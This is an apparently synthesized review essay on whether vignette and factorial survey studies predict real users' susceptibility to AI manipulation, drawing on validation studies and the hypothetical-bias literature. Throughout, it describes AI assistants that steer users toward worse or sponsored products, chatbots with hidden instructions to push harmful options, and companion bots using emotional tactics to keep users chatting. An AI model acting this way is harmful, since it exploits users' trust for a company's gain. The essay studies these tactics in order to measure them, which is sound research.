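# How well vignette studies predict real users' susceptibility to AI manipulation

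## What is a vignette study, and what would it have to predict?

In a vignette study, people respond to a situation that is described or shown to them but that they are not in. A respondent might read a few sentences about a job applicant, a patient or a conversation with a chatbot, and then rate how fair the situation seems or say what they would do. Social scientists developed the method to study judgments and norms, and many now use it to forecast behaviour. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) cites a review of 441 vignette experiments published between 1982 and 2018, 45 percent of which aimed to approximate what people actually do.

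*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), a study of when people want to know that a text had AI help, lists several practical advantages of vignettes: they are easy to vary, they can present situations that would be unethical to create, they give more context than an ordinary survey question, and they predict actual behaviour. Forster and Neugebauer, however, hold that the method was never meant to predict behaviour. The disagreement matters for research on AI manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning instead of giving reasons the person can weigh. The ethical case for vignettes is strongest for the worst manipulation, where a wrong prediction would also do the most harm.

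### One purchase, studied four ways

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help her choose a vacuum cleaner, and two models would meet her needs. The company behind the assistant earns a commission on the worse one, so the assistant praises that model at length and adds that the better one may not suit everyone. How often would this persuade someone to buy the worse one?

The cheapest approach is a vignette study, in which respondents read a written description of the scene. They read it in half a minute, then say which vacuum cleaner they would buy or whether the assistant behaved acceptably. None of them needs a vacuum cleaner or has typed a question to the assistant.

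A live-interaction experiment includes the conversation that a vignette study lacks, by having participants talk with a working AI system. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed either purchases or emotional problems with a chatbot. For each purchase, which was hypothetical, participants had one good option and three bad ones, such as a product that would leave the buyer dependent on it. Some participants got a neutral assistant, and others got one with hidden instructions to push a bad option.

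Researchers can also give participants a choice with real stakes. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a title from a real catalogue, which the participants expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Participants could then swap their book for one dollar, and only 30 to 39 percent, depending on the condition, kept the book, so the stakes were real but tiny. People's answers when nothing is at stake tend to differ from their choices when something is, a gap known as hypothetical bias, and stakes this small may not reduce it much.

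The remaining setting is weeks of ordinary use, with no researcher setting the task. A field experiment, meaning a randomised experiment conducted during people's ordinary activity, would change the assistant's behaviour for a random share of its users and then track what they bought. Chat logs are no substitute, because people leave the chat once they have their answer and make any purchase elsewhere. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, found 67 shopping episodes in a commercial database of consenting users' chats. In those episodes, users sent 47 follow-up messages after the advice, none of which reported a purchase or committed to one.

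Each step moves closer to the user the question is about, and each makes it harder to justify letting the manipulation succeed.

### Inside a factorial survey

The most developed kind of vignette study is the factorial survey, which randomly varies several features of the description to measure the effect of each. Gutfleisch's *An Introduction to Factorial Survey Experiments (FSE)* calls the features "dimensions", their possible values "levels", and the set of all combinations the "vignette universe". Three features with two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 vignettes, but seven features with three levels each and one with five give 3⁷ × 5 = 10,935.

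For the vacuum cleaner, a researcher might vary four things:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Tactic | plain facts; false urgency; running down the better model |
| Commission | disclosed; left out |
| Price | $80; $400 |
| History with the assistant | first conversation; a year of daily use |

That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 vignettes. In one, the respondent has used the assistant every day for a year, asks about vacuum cleaners, and hears that the $400 model is on offer until midnight.

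The researcher then randomly assigns each respondent a vignette or a set of them. Gutfleisch's guidelines suggest five to nine features and no more than ten vignettes per person, since too many vignettes tire people and too few features give them too little to judge by. Forster and Neugebauer, who studied how German employers choose apprentices, created 144 fictitious applicants, divided them into 18 sets of eight, and gave each recruiter one set at random.

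When there are too many possible vignettes to use them all, researchers use a carefully chosen subset. The study of AI disclosure had four two-level features for the writing process, which would make 16 combinations, and used a design with eight. A design of that type can separate the effect of each single feature from the effects of pairs of features, but it can't distinguish the effects of some pairs from those of other pairs. If false urgency worked only on long-standing users, a reduced design might not show it.

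The analysis is usually a regression. For respondent *i* and vignette *j*, with plain facts as the baseline tactic:

rating*ᵢⱼ* = *b*₀ + *b*₁·urgency + *b*₂·running down + *b*₃·disclosed + *b*₄·high price + *b*₅·long history + error*ᵢⱼ*

Here *b*₁ is the average difference in rating between vignettes with false urgency and vignettes with plain facts, when their other features are the same. If people rate their likelihood of buying at 5.2 out of 10 after plain facts and 4.6 after false urgency, *b*₁ is −0.6. Eight ratings from one person are less informative than one rating from each of eight people, so the analyst must allow the errors in each respondent's ratings to be correlated.

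Random assignment lets *b*₁ isolate the effect of the false-urgency wording on ratings. In real shops, false urgency tends to come with cheap goods and pushy sellers, and it is hard to tell which of them put the customer off. Auspurg, Hinz and Liebig, in *Complexity, Learning Effects and Plausibility of Vignettes in the Factorial Survey Design*, consider separating such factors the method's main strength. But randomising within the survey cannot show whether false urgency also lowers *purchases* by a similar amount, or raises them. That is a question of behavioural validity, the degree to which a study's answers match what people do in the corresponding real situation.

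### Forecasting, reacting and judging

Vignettes about AI manipulation come in three kinds, which differ in the respondent's task. They are easy to confuse because the text on the screen can be identical.

A self-forecast vignette asks people to predict how they would react to a situation. Reading that a shopping assistant earns a commission gives them a warning that real shoppers don't get, and most people can imagine seeing through a trick that has just been explained to them. They would therefore underestimate their susceptibility. They could well overestimate how indignant they would be, since saying they would delete the app takes little effort.

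An exposure vignette shows people an AI's reply to someone else's problem or an imagined one and measures their reaction directly, so they don't have to predict it. The reply should affect them less than it would a real user, because it was not written for them, they cannot answer back, and they have no use for the product. But the study also makes them read the whole reply, which a user in a hurry might skim, and that should increase its effect.

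In a judgment vignette, participants say whether described conduct is manipulative, acceptable or harmful. Their answers measure disapproval of a tactic, which may not match how much the tactic influences people. Using disapproval to estimate influence would overrate crude tactics, such as a threat that offends everyone but sways no one, and underrate smooth ones, such as a recommendation that sways people without offending them.

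So vignette studies have no single error to correct for. A review that averaged all three kinds could even get close to the truth by accident, if errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

### Asking for a judgment and using it as one

Judgment vignettes are useful in their own right. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) used them in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* to study how people evaluate political campaigns that send chatbots to talk to voters. They recruited 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the other side. The study was a two-by-two factorial survey with one vignette per person. In the vignette, the contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. It either shared information and left the rest to the voter, or tried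 to change the voter's mind with persuasion techniques, adapting its arguments to what the voter said.

Both features lowered people's opinion of the outreach. On seven-point scales, persuasive intent raised the perceived threat to people's freedom by 0.87 in the US and 0.79 in the UK, and lowered acceptability by 0.50 and 0.57. Using a chatbot lowered acceptability by about as much (0.58 and 0.55) but raised the perceived threat far less (0.19 and 0.27). It also hurt the reputation of the organisation responsible. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that the combined penalty would be larger than the sum of the two. In the US the interactions were not significant, and in the UK the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on four of the six outcomes.

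The method suits this study because the study is about people's judgments. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that most people will come across AI persuasion in news coverage well before any chatbot contacts them, so an opinion formed from a description is close to the opinion that matters for public trust. The persuasive version combines an aim, a set of techniques and tailoring to the individual, so the study can't identify which element people minded, but the finding that they minded the combination still holds.

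The result is harder to extend to susceptibility. The outcome closest to behaviour was respondents' stated interest in taking part in such an exchange, and the chatbot made no detectable difference to it in either country, even though people thought worse of the chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that they cannot confirm that negative evaluations lead people to avoid real systems. Their vignettes also openly state both the chatbot's nature and its intent, which they defend on the ground that regulators are moving towards mandatory disclosure. That defence is fair for campaigns that obey the rules, but it does not cover covert manipulation. A vignette that mentions a hidden motive reveals it to the reader, and one that leaves it out gives the reader nothing to judge.

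### Manipulation, harm and susceptibility

Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. One influential version of the first treats manipulation as hidden influence, which fits the assistant with the undisclosed commission but fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, since the target usually notices both. The trickery account also fits nagging poorly, and the pressure account hardly covers a quiet lie.

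To measure manipulation, a study needs only a working definition that separates it from ordinary persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study that also ran large live experiments, bases the distinction on the person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

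Some cases will remain hard for vignette studies to handle. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that asks only about the attribute on which the sponsored product excels. The shopper answers truthfully and the recommendation accurately reflects the answers, but the shopper can still end up with a worse product than if the assistant had considered all their preferences. A respondent seems very unlikely to object to a vignette in which an assistant politely asks about battery life. The study used only simulated shoppers.

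Akbulut and colleagues also separate two harms. Process harm is the wrong done by the manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it works. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt changes a person's mind or conduct and the change is bad for them. The two shopping experiments show that process harm can occur without outcome harm. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so a reader talked into one did not necessarily get a worse book, although the share of participants in the persuasion conditions who kept their book fell by about five points once they learned what had happened. Sabour and colleagues deliberately promoted bad options but ensured that nobody suffered from choosing them.

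Susceptibility is how much a manipulative attempt changes a person's beliefs or actions compared with a stated alternative. For a bad purchase,

susceptibility = P(bad choice | manipulative assistant) − P(bad choice | alternative)

Forgetting the second term would nearly double the estimated effect of manipulation in Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios. There, 61.4 percent of decisions shifted to a harmful option after a talk with the manipulative assistant, compared with 28.3 percent after a talk with the neutral one, a difference of about 33 points. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3 and 35.8 percent, a difference of 26.5 points.) The estimate also depends on the alternative used for comparison. In the e-book experiment, the persuading chatbot was 38.8 points ahead of the search page and 34.4 points ahead of a chatbot that only showed sponsored books first. The smaller figure better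 estimates the effect of persuasion because both conditions use a chatbot.

### Four targets

A vignette study could predict four things about real behaviour, and it can succeed at one while failing at another. It might predict the level of a behaviour, such as the share of users who buy the worse vacuum cleaner. It might predict the effect of a tactic, meaning how much the tactic changes that share. It might predict only how tactics rank by effect, or which people are most affected.

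Level and effect are the easiest to confuse. In this invented example, half the people get a neutral assistant and half get one that steers them. The figures are the share of people who choose the worse product.

| | Neutral assistant | Steering assistant | Average level | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette answers | 39% | 41% | 40% | 2 points |
| Ordinary use | 25% | 55% | 40% | 30 points |

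The vignette predicts the average exactly, so a company that checked it against overall sales would conclude that the method works and approve a tactic that sways 30 of every 100 users. A second invented case has the opposite problem.

| | Neutral assistant | Steering assistant | Average level | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette answers | 60% | 80% | 70% | 20 points |
| Ordinary use | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20 points |

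The vignette's sales forecast is off by a factor of three and a half, but its estimate of how many extra bad purchases the steering causes is exactly right when measured in percentage points. Applying the vignette's ratio to ordinary use would be badly wrong, because steering increases bad purchases by a third in the vignette and triples them in ordinary use.

The first pattern occurs in real data. Forster and Neugebauer sent fictitious applications to German employers and later showed the same employers similar applicants in a survey. The average invitation rates were close, at 54 percent in the field and 59 percent in the survey. But a Turkish name lowered the invitation rate by seven percentage points in the field and made no difference in the survey.

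Ranking manipulative tactics is a more modest target for a vignette study, and often all a regulator or safety team needs to decide what to look at first. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested the same five manipulative replies to a user's goodbye in live chats and in a vignette. In the live chats, a chatbot that said it had one more thing to say before the user left kept people there for 98 seconds on average, far longer than any other tactic and compared with 16 seconds after a neutral farewell. Ranking the tactics by vignette readers' intention to stop using the app would have put this one last. It scored 43 out of 100, no higher than the neutral farewell at 46, while a message in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm scored 74 but had kept people in the live chats for 63 seconds.

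This is an imperfect test of the vignette, because the same person could both stay for another minute and give up the app. It does show that the result depends heavily on which question readers are asked. The same readers rated the "one more thing" message as more manipulative than the neutral one, but their forecasts of their own behaviour did not differ between the two.

Which people are most affected is the hardest of the four to predict. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people who see AI as risky reacted more harshly to chatbot outreach on most measures, but those people may be on their guard and so the least likely to be swayed. Sabour and colleagues found that participants with lower self-esteem shifted more often to bad financial choices, but the study had 233 participants and examined many traits, so this result is at best a reason to investigate further. If a researcher splits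 a sample into two equal groups and compares a tactic's effect between them, the standard error of that comparison is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people.

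## How well have factorial surveys predicted behaviour where it could be checked?

To check a vignette study, researchers need a record of what people did when they faced the same choice in real life. Most vignette studies have no such record. *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments*, Treischl and Wolbring's review of 441 experiments, lists the method's ability to predict behaviour among its unresolved questions. According to Forster and Neugebauer, the share of experiments that aim to approximate behaviour has grown since 2010, so researchers increasingly rely on the method to predict behaviour, though few of them have tested whether it does.

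The two strongest tests, one on Swiss voters and one on German employers, reached opposite conclusions.

### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual foreign residents' citizenship applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's sex, age, country of origin, education, years in Switzerland, language skills and integration, and voted by secret ballot on each application. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, saw that these votes resembled a vignette study with real consequences. Nobody had randomised the applicants' characteristics, but the researchers knew what information voters had received, so they could estimate the effect of one characteristic while holding the others constant.

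Origin mattered most. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education reduced rejections by about 3 points, and sex, age and years since arrival made almost no difference.

In 2014, the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and analysed the answers of those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. Each person completed ten tasks in one of five formats, assigned at random. Some formats were vignettes, which described the applicant in a short paragraph. The others were conjoint designs, which presented the same features in a table. The researchers later gave one of the conjoint formats to students and staff at a university in Zurich.

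| Format | Task | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | Accept or reject each of two applicants, side by side in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Paired vignette | Accept or reject each of two applicants, in two paragraphs | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Single vignette | Accept or reject one applicant, in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
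| Paired conjoint, forced choice | Pick one of two applicants | 4 points | 21 points | – |
| Single conjoint | Accept or reject one applicant, in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | Pick one of two applicants | 7 points | 28 points | – |

Each error is the difference between a characteristic's effect in the survey and its effect in the votes, and the averages cover 21 effects.

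The paired conjoint reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. None of the single vignette's origin effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, even though it looked most like the real leaflets and is probably the most common design in the social sciences. Its average error of 4 points doesn't reveal this failure, because four of the 21 real effects were penalties of around 17 points and most of the rest were near zero. A survey that estimated every effect as zero would also have had an average error of roughly 4 points.

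For each survey, Hainmueller and colleagues used the effects estimated from it to predict how often voters would reject each real applicant, then compared these predictions with those of a model fitted to the actual votes. The correlation between the two sets of predictions was 0.75 for the paired conjoint, 0.44 for the single vignette and 0.23 for the university sample.

Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that paired formats do better because they make people pay attention. A respondent who accepts everyone adds nothing to the estimated effect of origin, and fewer people accepted everyone in the paired formats. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. People in the paired formats judged twenty applicants instead of ten, so they had more chances to reject somebody. They also spent about 60 percent longer on the task, which is less time per applicant.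 And if inattention explained the whole difference, a drop from 44 to 28 percent in the share of respondents who rejected anyone would shrink a 17-point penalty to about 11 points, which is still large.

Changing the respondents reduced accuracy more than changing the format did. On the same forced-choice task, the average error was 4 points among voters and 7 among university students and staff. The students and staff did not penalise Turkish or Yugoslav applicants at all, so a researcher with only this sample would have missed the main factor that decided the referendums. They did penalise Germans and Austrians, by 10 and 8 points, and they gave education, language skills and length of residence far more weight than the real voters had.

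Even the best format, the paired conjoint, underestimated the rejection rate. Its results implied that voters would reject 21 percent of the actual applicants, but they rejected 37 percent.

### German employers and two sets of applicants

Forster and Neugebauer collected their own behavioural data to compare with a survey. In 2022 they replied to 3,002 advertisements for apprenticeships in electronics, laboratory work, administration and media, sending each employer one fictitious application. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name, and whether the applicant had entered the job market straight from upper secondary school or after dropping out of college. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to a survey, without mentioning the earlier application. The 480 employers who completed it each judged eight applicants, giving 3,840 ratings.

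The survey was unusually realistic. Each vignette contained a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate. Recruiters rated the applicants one by one, then saw all eight on a page and decided whom to invite. This matched how recruiters had described their work in earlier interviews. Ninety-four percent of respondents made hiring decisions, alone or with colleagues.

| | Field | Survey |
|---|---|---|
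| Average invitation rate | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of having dropped out of college | +2.8 points (not significant) | −5.0 points |

The survey did not detect the penalty for Turkish names, though its sample was large enough to rule out a penalty of more than about 2.5 points (the standard error was 1.1 points). The result for college dropouts was more surprising. Forster and Neugebauer had expected the survey to predict behaviour better here, because recruiters have no need to hide their views about an applicant's education. But recruiters rated dropouts lower in the survey after treating them no worse in practice.

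Forster and Neugebauer had also predicted that the survey would be more accurate among honest and careful respondents. They measured honesty with a six-item scale of people's tendency to flatter themselves, with items such as "In an argument, I always remain factual and objective". They measured care by the time spent on each vignette, which averaged 31 seconds, and by a questionnaire on attitudes to surveys. They split respondents into low, middle and high groups on each measure, and no group showed the penalty for Turkish names. The honesty measure is the less convincing test, because people who admit that they aren't always objective in an argument may still hide a preference for German applicants, or fail to notice that they have one.

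Six further checks dealt with other suspicions:

- Seeing eight applicants might have alerted recruiters to the interest in ethnicity, so the researchers analysed only the first vignette each recruiter saw.
- Someone else at the firm might have read the real application, so they kept only recruiters who hired alone.
- Some recruiters might have found the profiles artificial, so they kept only the 61 percent who said the profiles closely resembled their usual applicants.
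- The survey varied grades and family background, which the field applications did not, so they kept only vignettes with average values for both.
- The result might have depended on how they coded the answers, so they tried other codings.
- The employers who answered the survey might have been unusual, so they looked at how those same employers had treated the field applications.

None of these checks brought the survey results closer to the field results. However, the first and last checks leave only 480 observations on one side of the comparison, so the standard error of a difference in invitation rates is about 4.5 points. Neither check is therefore very informative about a 7-point effect.

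### Was the German comparison fair?

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the two halves of the German study were too different to compare. The halves used different names and photos. The survey respondents knew the researchers could identify them, and more than half had recently invited a fictitious applicant who then turned them down.

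Pickett's most serious objection is that applicants varied more in the survey than in the field experiment. Everyone in the field experiment had average grades, a middling family background and a full upper secondary education. The survey added applicants with better and worse grades, richer and poorer parents, and a lower school certificate. People tend to give a feature more weight when it varies more, which leaves less weight for everything else. By Pickett's count, only 310 of the 3,840 vignettes matched the field applications on these three features, and recruiters saw 272 of those after vignettes that did not.

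Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that the survey and the field experiment could not match perfectly, because identical applicants would have exposed the field experiment. The fictitious applicants in the field also competed with real ones, whom researchers could not control, and the survey included the lower school certificate to imitate that competition. When the researchers adjusted for the names and photos used, the estimated penalty for a Turkish name stayed at about zero. But adjusting for names doubled the standard error to 2.4 points, so that estimate does not rule out a penalty of nearly 5 points.

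Pickett is right that the study cannot show that the errors occurred because the survey was hypothetical. The extra variation in education could explain why recruiters cared more about it in the survey, and perhaps why they overlooked the names. Restricting the analysis to the 310 matching vignettes would not settle the question, because the standard error would be over 5 points.

But Pickett's explanation is nearly as worrying for forecasting behaviour as the one it replaces, because researchers rarely know what range of alternatives people face in a real decision. If a vignette's results depend on guessing that range correctly, a forecast can go wrong even when every respondent is honest.

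### Evidence from other decisions

Two other comparisons concern hiring. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian published the better known one in 2005. Its field experiment, described in *The mark of a criminal record*, took place in Milwaukee in 2001, under a state law that lets employers consider past crimes only if they closely relate to the job. Employers who later said in a telephone survey that they were open to hiring ex-offenders had not acted that way when one applied. The comparison has two flaws. Pickett points out that people struggle to remember a paragraph read to them over the telephone, and Forster and Neugebauer note that the survey asked about hiring while the field experiment measured invitations to interview.

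Wulff and Villadsen (2019), in *Are Survey Experiments as Valid as Field Experiments in Management Research?*, followed a field experiment on ethnic discrimination with two survey experiments. They found discrimination in the field but not among respondents from an online panel. Those respondents were not the employers from the field experiment, so either the method or the sample could explain the difference.

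In *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, Petzold and Wolbring avoided that problem by randomly dividing 280 students at a German university into two groups. One group received an email that appeared to be meant for a stranger, telling him that he had won a scholarship and had to confirm it within a month. The other group saw a picture of the same email and said how likely they would be to alert the sender. The researchers varied whether the stranger's name was German or Arabic and whether the scholarship was worth €897 or €100 a month.

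In the survey, 66.5 percent of respondents gave the highest rating for replying. Only 37.9 percent of the students who received the email replied, although spam filters may have caught some of the messages. In both groups, people were more helpful when the larger scholarship was at stake, and the name made no significant difference. Petzold and Wolbring conclude that researchers can trust the direction and relative size of effects in a factorial survey, but not the levels.

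This is weaker evidence than it seems. In the field, the larger scholarship raised the reply rate by about 20 percentage points, but with 140 people the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 38. In the survey, it raised the average rating by only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, partly because most people had already chosen 10. The evidence of agreement about names is weaker still, because the field estimate is compatible with an Arabic name reducing replies by as much as 22 points. The experiment could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one German employers imposed.

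Vignettes have predicted behaviour less well in larger studies of more demanding acts. Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 rural residents in three Chinese provinces about land disputes. The survey presented invented grievances and also asked what people had done about real ones. The vignettes overstated how often people take legal action, especially demanding action such as petitioning the government or going to court. They also differed significantly from the reports of real disputes on how political connections and legal knowledge affect the decision to act. Those reports were people's own accounts of their past, which may be inaccurate.

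In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) asked Hungarian internet users how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data, then invited them to do so nine months later. Of the 769 eligible people, 62 percent consented and 21 percent donated their data. Among those who had rated their willingness at 10 out of 10, 35 percent donated, compared with 8 percent of those who had answered zero.

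The survey was also misleading about who would donate. People who scored high on the personality trait openness were far more willing in the survey but no more likely to donate. Education had no clear effect on willingness, but the predicted chance of donating rose from under 10 percent for the least educated to over 30 percent for graduates. Donating meant downloading files from at least two companies and then uploading them, and 24 percent of the sample gave up partway. Kmetty and Stefkovics did not test whether the features that differed between vignettes, such as the payment offered, had the same effect on real donations.

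### What separates the successes from the failures?

Petzold and Wolbring propose that vignettes fail when there is a socially approved answer and acting on it is burdensome. Survey respondents can give that answer without bearing the burden. Möller and Petzold, in *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, a 2026 conference paper, apply this idea to 16 validation studies. Where norms were weak or the burden was low, vignettes often identified the right causes of behaviour but overstated how common it was. Where norms were strong and the burden was high, as with hiring discrimination and compliance with regulations, vignette results were wrong about both the causes and how common the behaviour was.

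The individual results are a harder test for this and for some simpler explanations.

| Result | Costly act? | Sensitive? | Same people? | Same outcome? | Effect reproduced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss voters, origin, paired conjoint | No | Yes | Same municipalities | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss voters, origin, single vignette | No | Yes | Same municipalities | Yes | No |
| University sample, origin | No | Yes | No | No, forced choice | No |
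| German employers, Turkish name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| German employers, college dropout | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| US employers, criminal record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, hiring against interview | No |
| Misdirected email, value of scholarship | No | No | Random halves of one sample | No, rating against reply | Direction only |

How demanding an act is has the best support as an explanation for the overstatement. Whiting and Ma compared several acts within one survey, and the overstatement was greatest for the demanding ones. But this does not reliably predict whether a survey gets the actual rate right. The survey badly overstated how often people reply to an email, which takes a minute, while the German survey came within five points of the real rate for interviewing an applicant, which takes hours.

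**Sensitivity** explains the results less well. The German survey also predicted poorly for education, which is not a sensitive subject, while the paired conjoint predicted well for ethnic origin, which is. Researchers also disagree about how to classify the Swiss votes. Petzold and Wolbring place them among decisions with few social expectations attached, while Hainmueller and colleagues considered them a hard test because the topic was so charged, and note that the Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin. If reviewers can decide how sensitive a topic was after they know the result, the sensitivity explanation becomes very hard to refute.

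Matching the sample seems to be necessary but not sufficient. The university sample did much worse than the voters on an identical task, but the German study predicted behaviour poorly even though it surveyed the same employers. Matching the outcome did not fix this either. Forster and Neugebauer asked for the same yes-or-no decision they had measured in the field, and the results barely changed when they used the rating scale instead.

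Factorial surveys may have predicted Swiss voters' behaviour better than recruiters' because more of the voters' decision fits into a survey. The Swiss leaflet contained most of what a voter knew about an applicant, so a survey could reproduce almost the whole basis for the vote. No survey could reproduce the pile of other applications on a recruiter's desk. The voters had also cast such votes before, and this familiarity could have helped, but it may matter less, since recruiters choose between job applicants for a living and their answers were still wrong.

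The two strongest studies reached opposite conclusions, but in both, people's survey answers gave too much weight to reasons they could defend and too little to influences they would not defend or perhaps did not notice. Swiss respondents in several formats favoured long residence, which had hardly mattered in the votes, and they understated the penalty for origin in the formats that showed one case at a time. German recruiters in their survey gave weight to education and none to names. The university sample also fits the pattern, except that it penalised Germans and Austrians. The main exception is the paired conjoint, which captured the penalty for origin almost in full. A survey can therefore detect an influence that people would not defend, at least when it shows them two cases side by side.

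### The conditions a manipulative assistant meets

Vignettes have predicted behaviour worst when a strong norm favours a demanding act. This is the case for a shopper whose assistant earns a commission on the worse vacuum cleaner. The shopper can accept the recommendation with one click, but resisting it means an evening of reading reviews. Saying in a survey that they would resist takes no effort, and few people like to describe themselves as easily led.

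In most of these studies, vignettes overstated how many people would act, for example by donating data or going to court, because acting took effort. Following an assistant's advice saves effort, so a vignette would probably understate how many people go along with it.

Researchers can meet some of the conditions through study design. They can recruit people who use the assistant, and ask which product they would buy rather than how they feel about the conversation. It is harder to recruit people when they are vulnerable, such as someone who turns to a chatbot in distress late at night. Familiarity may not help much. Many people are used to shopping with an assistant, but they may never find out if they end up with the worse product, so they have little chance to learn how often steering works on them.

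A conversation is also much harder to reproduce in a survey than a Swiss leaflet. The assistant's replies depend on what the user types, so no fixed text can contain all the information the user will have. The paired format that worked in Switzerland would create a new problem, because showing a steered conversation next to a neutral one would make the steering obvious.

The largest gap is that none of the validation studies tested an attempt to influence people's judgment. They varied features of what people were judging, such as an applicant's origin or the value of a scholarship. The nearest equivalent is probably the Turkish name, whose effect the German survey did not detect. A recruiter would not give the name as a reason for a decision, just as a shopper would not give the assistant's commission as a reason for buying.

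## How much do answers change when the stakes are real?

People answering a survey can say they would spend money without losing any, and can say they would resist a manipulative assistant without making any effort. Since the early 1970s, economists have studied the problem with money by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they do pay. They now have hundreds of these comparisons and several ways to correct the survey answers, which researchers might want to borrow for studies of AI manipulation.

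### How economists measure the gap

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers offer the same product in the same way to two groups, only one of which has to pay. Getting honest figures from the paying group is difficult because buyers usually gain by pretending a product is worth little to them. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes one solution, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, along with several kinds of auction. In the lottery, a participant names the most she would pay for a mug, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she must buy the mug at that price. Otherwise she can't buy it.

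Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her. If she says $8 and the researcher draws $7, she has to pay more than the mug is worth. If she says $4 and the researcher draws $5, she misses a bargain, so her best answer is $6. The other group answers the same question knowing that no money will change hands. If that group's average is $9 and the paying group's is $6, the ratio of hypothetical to real value is 1.5.

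Studies need to measure hypothetical and real values with the same method, because the method can change the answers. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, criticise an earlier comparison that used an open question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones. Two of its ratios were at least 17 times the average of the others of their type, and nobody can tell how much of that came from the missing payment and how much from the change of method.

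In these comparisons, the "real" choices are usually still made in an experiment. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed studies in which people choose between options described by several features. In 39 of them, the realistic choices came from another choice experiment with some real consequences. Only seven used choices that people made in ordinary life without knowing they were being observed.

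### A fifth more, twice as much or three times?

*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experimental studies and estimated that hypothetical values were about three times real ones. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that used the same method for both values and reported what people would pay in money. Across those 28 studies, which had 83 pairs of values, the median ratio of hypothetical to real values was only 1.35.

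Later analyses fall on both sides of that figure. In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020) found an average ratio of about two across 462 pairs from 87 studies. Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 132 studies and also found an almost twofold difference, according to Ohio State University's *Study suggests people overestimate what they’re willing to pay when answering surveys*. Schmidt and Bijmolt found an average overstatement of 21 percent, but included only private goods (things people buy for themselves).

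| Analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | – | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 132 | 908 | almost 2 | – |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 | – |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of average. Murphy and colleagues' ratios ran from 0.76 to 25.08, with a mean of 2.60, close to List and Gallet's figure, and a median of 1.35. A few very large ratios raise the mean much more than the median. If five studies had ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 10, the median would be 1.4 and the mean 3.04. Without the last study, the mean would be 1.3.

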